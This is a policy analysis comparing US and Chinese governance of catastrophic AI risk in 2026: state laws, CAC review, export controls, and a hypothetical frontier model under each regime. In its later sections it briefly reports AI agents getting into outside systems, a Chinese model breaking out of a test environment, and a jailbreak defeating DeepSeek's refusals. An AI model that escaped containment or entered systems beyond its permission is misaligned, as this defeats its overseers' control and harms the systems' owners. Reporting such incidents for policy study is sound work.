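The American advantage is fairly clear in what companies choose to do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) reports that twelve companies worldwide had published safety frameworks by December 2025. The three Chinese companies that promised to do so at the 2024 Seoul summit had not. Eight of the summit's 20 signatories broke that promise, including at least five non-Chinese companies. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before it released the weights of its V3.2 model.

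Chinese companies probably do more risk testing than they disclose, though nobody outside them can say how much more. Zhang and colleagues cite a press report that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without publishing the results. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results of risk evaluations.

Companies can also abandon voluntary safety practices. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. California's SB 53, which had taken effect a month earlier, makes part of US companies' voluntary practice mandatory by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The federal government has imposed no similar requirement.

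### Seven questions

China's binding rules changed less than America's over these two years, so the table gives them at one date.

| Question | US, December 2024 | US, December 2025 | US, December 2026 | China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models do binding rules cover? | Above 10^26 operations, including planned models | None | Above 10^26 operations, from the start of training (California) | Public services that can influence opinion, of any size |
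| Does the duty target catastrophic risk? | Yes: reports on tests and weight security | No duty in force | Yes: safety frameworks that large developers must follow | Barely; it targets content |
| Does anyone test before release? | AI Safety Institute, if the developer agrees | CAISI, if the developer agrees | CAISSI and the NSA, if the developer agrees | The company and the CAC, always, mainly for content |
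| Who verifies the developer's claims? | Nobody | Nobody | California's attorney general, after the fact; Illinois auditors from 2028 | The CAC, mainly for content |
| Can the state stop a model? | No specific power | No specific power | No specific power, though export controls blocked foreign users in June | Yes, if it is a public service |
| What must happen after an incident? | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI | Developer reports to California, if the harm is grave enough | Hacked organization reports within hours; the developer may not have to |
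| How easily can the regime be undone? | One presidential signature | Nothing binding to undo | State law: the legislature or Congress. Federal scheme: one signature | Regulators can rewrite their own rules |

American governance was at its weakest in December 2025. Trump had ended the federal reporting requirement, and SB 53, which Newsom had signed, would not take effect until January. A year later, the rules were stricter than Biden's in some ways, because a large developer could now be fined for breaking its own framework. They were looser in others, because the federal government no longer had a right to information about large training runs, the security of model weights or the location of large computing clusters.

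The American threshold of 10^26 operations also misses important models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, as of October 20, no released Chinese model was estimated to have crossed it. The largest was estimated at roughly 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. An American business that downloads Kimi K3 is therefore probably using a model with real hacking ability that no US frontier law covers. China's rules have no compute threshold, but they don't cover a model of any size until the public can use it.

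On testing, Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, credits the United States with the older research tradition and China with more practice in registering and testing models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has also begun testing for dangerous abilities. According to Zhang and colleagues, it evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. Developers are not required to pass the evaluation.

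China's power to stop a public service is much clearer than anything in American law. Washington improvised in June, when it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. A trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities listed the order on June 22, and the July 6 issue listed its withdrawal. The federal government can therefore interfere with a model quickly, but this order applied to foreign users and lasted a few weeks, and no law sets out when the government should do it again.

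China's regime is formally easier to undo than the American one. It consists mostly of administrative rules, which lets the government impose nationwide requirements relatively quickly, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. Officials could loosen those rules just as quickly, without needing legislative approval or facing an election. So far, though, they have steadily added rules for about four years, whereas the American federal regime lasted less than fifteen months. California's law is now probably the hardest of these measures to repeal, unless Congress overrides it.

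### One closed model in both countries

Suppose a company in California and a company in Shanghai each use 2 × 10^26 operations to train the same 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Both earn more than $1 billion a year. Training starts in January 2027, under the rules as they stood in December 2026, with New York's RAISE Act newly in force. The Shanghai training run would be ten times larger than any known Chinese one.

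Each company first offers the model as a closed service, meaning that customers send requests to its servers and never receive the weights.

| Stage | California company | Shanghai company |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No report to Washington; must have a published framework and be on file in New York | No AI-specific report |
| Three months of internal use | Sends confidential risk summaries to California and New York | No AI-specific duty |
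| Before release | May offer the model to the NSA for up to 30 days | Must pass the CAC's review, which usually takes several months |
| Release | Publishes a transparency report and launches the same day | Launches after approval |
| An agent enters a hospital's systems; nobody is hurt | Probably no legal duty to report; federal guidance asks it to tell the hospital | The hospital reports within four hours, or one if it is critical infrastructure, when the incident is serious enough |
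| The company skipped a safeguard it had promised | Fines of up to $1 million in each state; the service continues | No penalty if the promise was voluntary |

Now suppose the model can give expert help with making a pathogen to anyone who gets around its refusals. The California company would probably find this out, because its framework has to say how it tests for such abilities. It would describe the result in its report and apply whatever safeguards its framework requires, even if they are weak. State officials would receive a summary but could not delay the release. The Shanghai company might never test for the ability. The CAC's reviewers would see a chatbot that refuses dangerous questions and might well approve it, but if they learned of the problem, they could keep the service off the market.

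The American system is therefore more likely to find the danger, and the Chinese system is better able to act on it.

The Shanghai company could also avoid the review by serving only customers abroad, because the Interim Measures don't apply to those services. China's draft export controls on AI wouldn't cover it either. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains that the commerce ministry intends to exclude customers who use a model through a programming interface, a website or an app, since they never obtain the technology.

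### The same model with downloadable weights

Publishing the weights doesn't change the companies' duties during training and internal use. The California company must still publish a transparency report, because SB 53 counts giving outsiders the model as deploying it. The law adds no further requirements for a release that the company can't take back.

In China, a company that publishes model weights without running a public service quite possibly falls outside the CAC's filing procedure. But on October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. A company would need a license to export the core technology of a model that used at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten by one of several measures. The example model meets the first two criteria. By ChinaTalk's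 count, four Chinese models already exceed the parameter threshold.

The license requirement is still a draft, but since October 16 companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies, including agreements that let a foreign customer use a model's weights. The ministry also proposes an automatic license for open-source releases. If the draft becomes final, the Shanghai company would probably only have to submit a form before publishing. ChinaTalk regards the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property. Even so, they would give Beijing a record of each large release and a procedure it could tighten later. The American export rule of January 2025, which used the same compute threshold, was dropped by that May.

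Once a model's weights are published, neither government can do much. Anyone can remove the refusals and run the model on their own machines, where the developer has no logs. SB 53's reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, which might never happen. The New York and California fines would still apply if the company had broken its own framework, but they would not bring back the copies already downloaded.

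This already happens on a smaller scale. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models more often than American companies do, so the gap in both countries' rules has mattered more for Chinese models so far.

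### The case that the United States still leads

Few specialists defend the American lead without qualification. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* comes close to doing so on company conduct, saying that Chinese AI would be somewhat less worrying if Chinese companies took the same "commendable but insufficient" steps as their American peers. Sheehan thinks the United States currently leads in testing for dangerous abilities but that Chinese researchers could overtake it. Amodei's argument depends on the American lead being worth protecting.

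The best evidence that US governance of catastrophic risk still exceeds China's is that two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, define catastrophic risk and require large developers to publish how they handle it. No binding Chinese rule does this. US government testers also published results on dangerous capabilities, at least until 2026, and California and Illinois protect employees who raise concerns.

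The US also benefits from a free press. Reuters and the research lab Transluce revealed agent incidents that companies had not disclosed. Chinese journalists have much less freedom to embarrass a regulator or a favored company, so a similar incident in a Chinese lab could easily stay secret.

But the federal government did little of this and opposed some of it. Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026) describes a dual system in which Washington promotes innovation and the states regulate risk. If "US governance" means only federal action, the American lead in rules on catastrophic risk nearly disappears.

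### Whether state law counts as US governance

State law clearly counts if the question is which rules American developers face. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. A framework published there is public everywhere, and the company must follow it wherever its engineers work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American state bills and foreign rules share four measures: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks found. Other countries would count a law with that content as frontier regulation. Zhang and colleagues point out that the federal government generally can't override such laws without an act of Congress.

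But states lack some of the powers needed to manage catastrophic risk. California can't run classified weapons tests, control exports or use the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on. If a confidential summary in New York showed that an unreleased model could help build a biological weapon, the state's regulator could pass the summary to federal officials, but no rule would require it to.

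The argument for chip controls concerns the federal government, which would hold the lead in AI and decide how to use it. State laws show that American democracy can produce rules on catastrophic risk, but they are weak evidence that Washington would use its lead carefully, because the White House spent 2025 and 2026 trying to limit them.

### The case that China has drawn level or moved ahead

Sheehan calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world, and says they didn't dramatically slow innovation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, argues in an Arabic-language commentary for the newspaper *Al Bayan* that some Chinese rules are tougher than their Western counterparts. Several companies removed AI agents from app stores to make sure they complied with the new rules on companion chatbots. In September, China's highest court held that makers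 and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property.

Neither of them claims that China governs catastrophic risk better. Sheehan advises the United States against copying China's system because much of it conflicts with free speech and limits on state power. The claim that China does better has to rest on the form of its rules, which are national and binding, apply before release, and are backed by the power to halt a service. Caixin Global notes that American federal policy explicitly avoids mandatory filing, licensing and approval.

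China's regulators can also move fast. Zhang and colleagues report that in early 2026, after the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments, central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. In October, the Party leadership and the State Council called for monitoring, risk-warning and emergency-response systems for AI, though VOA notes that the document leaves the details to individual agencies.

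One objection is that China's binding rules don't target catastrophic risk. Sacks herself says the pre-release review mainly checks that models obey China's censorship requirements. Enforcement in 2026 has also mostly concerned other issues. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes it to labeling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. According to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026), the authorities' stated concerns when they began building a national safety benchmark for models in July included leaked data and false answers. Defenders of the Chinese system could reply that strict content review still makes models safer as a side effect.

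### Whether content rules restrain catastrophic risk

Such a side effect is plausible. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse questions about terrorism will probably also train it to refuse questions about nerve agents. The review delays each release by months, which gives the company time to notice problems. Providers must also report users who break the law.

CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek are the best evidence against counting China's content rules as protection from catastrophic risk. DeepSeek offers a public chatbot in China, so it had presumably completed the required filing, yet a common jailbreak got past the refusals of its most secure model. CAISI ran the downloaded weights without any filters that DeepSeek's own service may add, so the result is weaker evidence about the public chatbot. But it suggests that any protection the content rules provide is easy to remove from a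 model that anyone can download.

Recent changes at Chinese companies are weak evidence for the side effect, because the companies were reacting to a draft rule aimed at a dangerous ability. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. These steps followed the October export proposal, which includes a ban on exporting AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. That companies reacted to a draft is evidence of Beijing's influence over them, and it suggests that regulators who want to reduce cyber risk should regulate it directly.

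Even targeted restraint has had modest results. Colville finds in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that a Moonshot model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark, although Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber data from its training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that no current method can eliminate a model's risk.

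Content rules probably help most when an ordinary user asks a public chatbot for something dangerous. They do almost nothing to prevent accidents during training or misuse of downloaded weights.

The chip shortage has arguably restrained Chinese developers more than any Chinese safety rule, because it is a large part of why no known Chinese model has reached 10^26 operations. The shortage might not last. Consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

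Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators make their review a real check on catastrophic risk by approving a model only if its developer has a safety framework and the model passes tests for dangerous abilities. They suggest that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing tests could be used. The proposal is good, but regulators removed a warning about weapons and self-copying models before issuing the current standard, so there is no strong reason to expect them to adopt it soon. For now, China has a more developed regulatory system than the US but does less with it to address catastrophic risk.

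### The case that neither country governs it adequately

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* finds that in both governments, the people who know how to test models often lack authority, and the people with authority lack the specialized ability to test. For example, CAISI has skilled evaluators but can only ask for access, while the CAC can block a chatbot but mostly tests for content.

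A survey of 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Using public information up to August 31, it found that only six countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses, and only five had them for reducing risk and controlling deployment. About two-thirds had them for setting standards, which is easier. The CAC cohosts the conference, so CAC officials have an interest in a favorable assessment of China, though the survey's coleaders include a researcher at the University of Cambridge as well as one in Beijing. The organizers warn against treating the results as a ranking.

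The summer's incidents are stronger evidence. Agents from several American companies got into outside systems, and no report is known to have reached California under SB 53. Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Regulators in the developers' home countries are not known to have discovered any of these incidents themselves.

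The United States is slightly ahead of China on rules specific to catastrophic risk, mainly because of California. An opponent could fairly object that "adequate" sets a standard no country meets, and that calling both governments inadequate could hide a difference that matters to officials who must compare them when deciding where advanced chips go.

But even a modest standard would require someone other than the developer to test a frontier model for help with weapons and cyberattacks before release, and would let someone delay the release if the results are bad. In December 2026, the United States had expert testers, but testing was not mandatory and no one had a clear power to delay a release. China had mandatory testing and the power to delay, but did not test for those dangers. The FRONTIER Act would bring the United States much closer to this standard, but it was still in committee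 when last listed. The claim that neither government is doing enough is the best supported of the three.

### What secrecy hides

The comparison could change if more of the evidence were public. The NSA's threshold for covered models and its test methods are classified. If it has examined every leading American model and the companies have fixed what it found, the voluntary scheme works much better than its legal terms suggest. If only one or two companies took part, there is very little federal testing to compare with China's review. CAISI could have given outsiders some idea of how much testing takes place, but it no longer publishes assessments.

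California's files are also closed to the public, and the anonymized incident totals due from January 2027 may provide little evidence. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell outside the definition of an incident, or that companies failed to report them.

China's CAC does not name the services it rejects or publish its test results. Security agencies may privately test Chinese models for weapons and hacking abilities, as the NSA does in the United States, but there is no public evidence either way. DeepSeek's unpublished tests might show that Chinese companies are more careful than they appear.

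The planned US–China dialogue could fill some of these gaps for officials, if not for the public. Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other's assurances, but he argues that each can often tell from a long technical discussion whether the other has thought seriously about a risk and tried to build safeguards against it.
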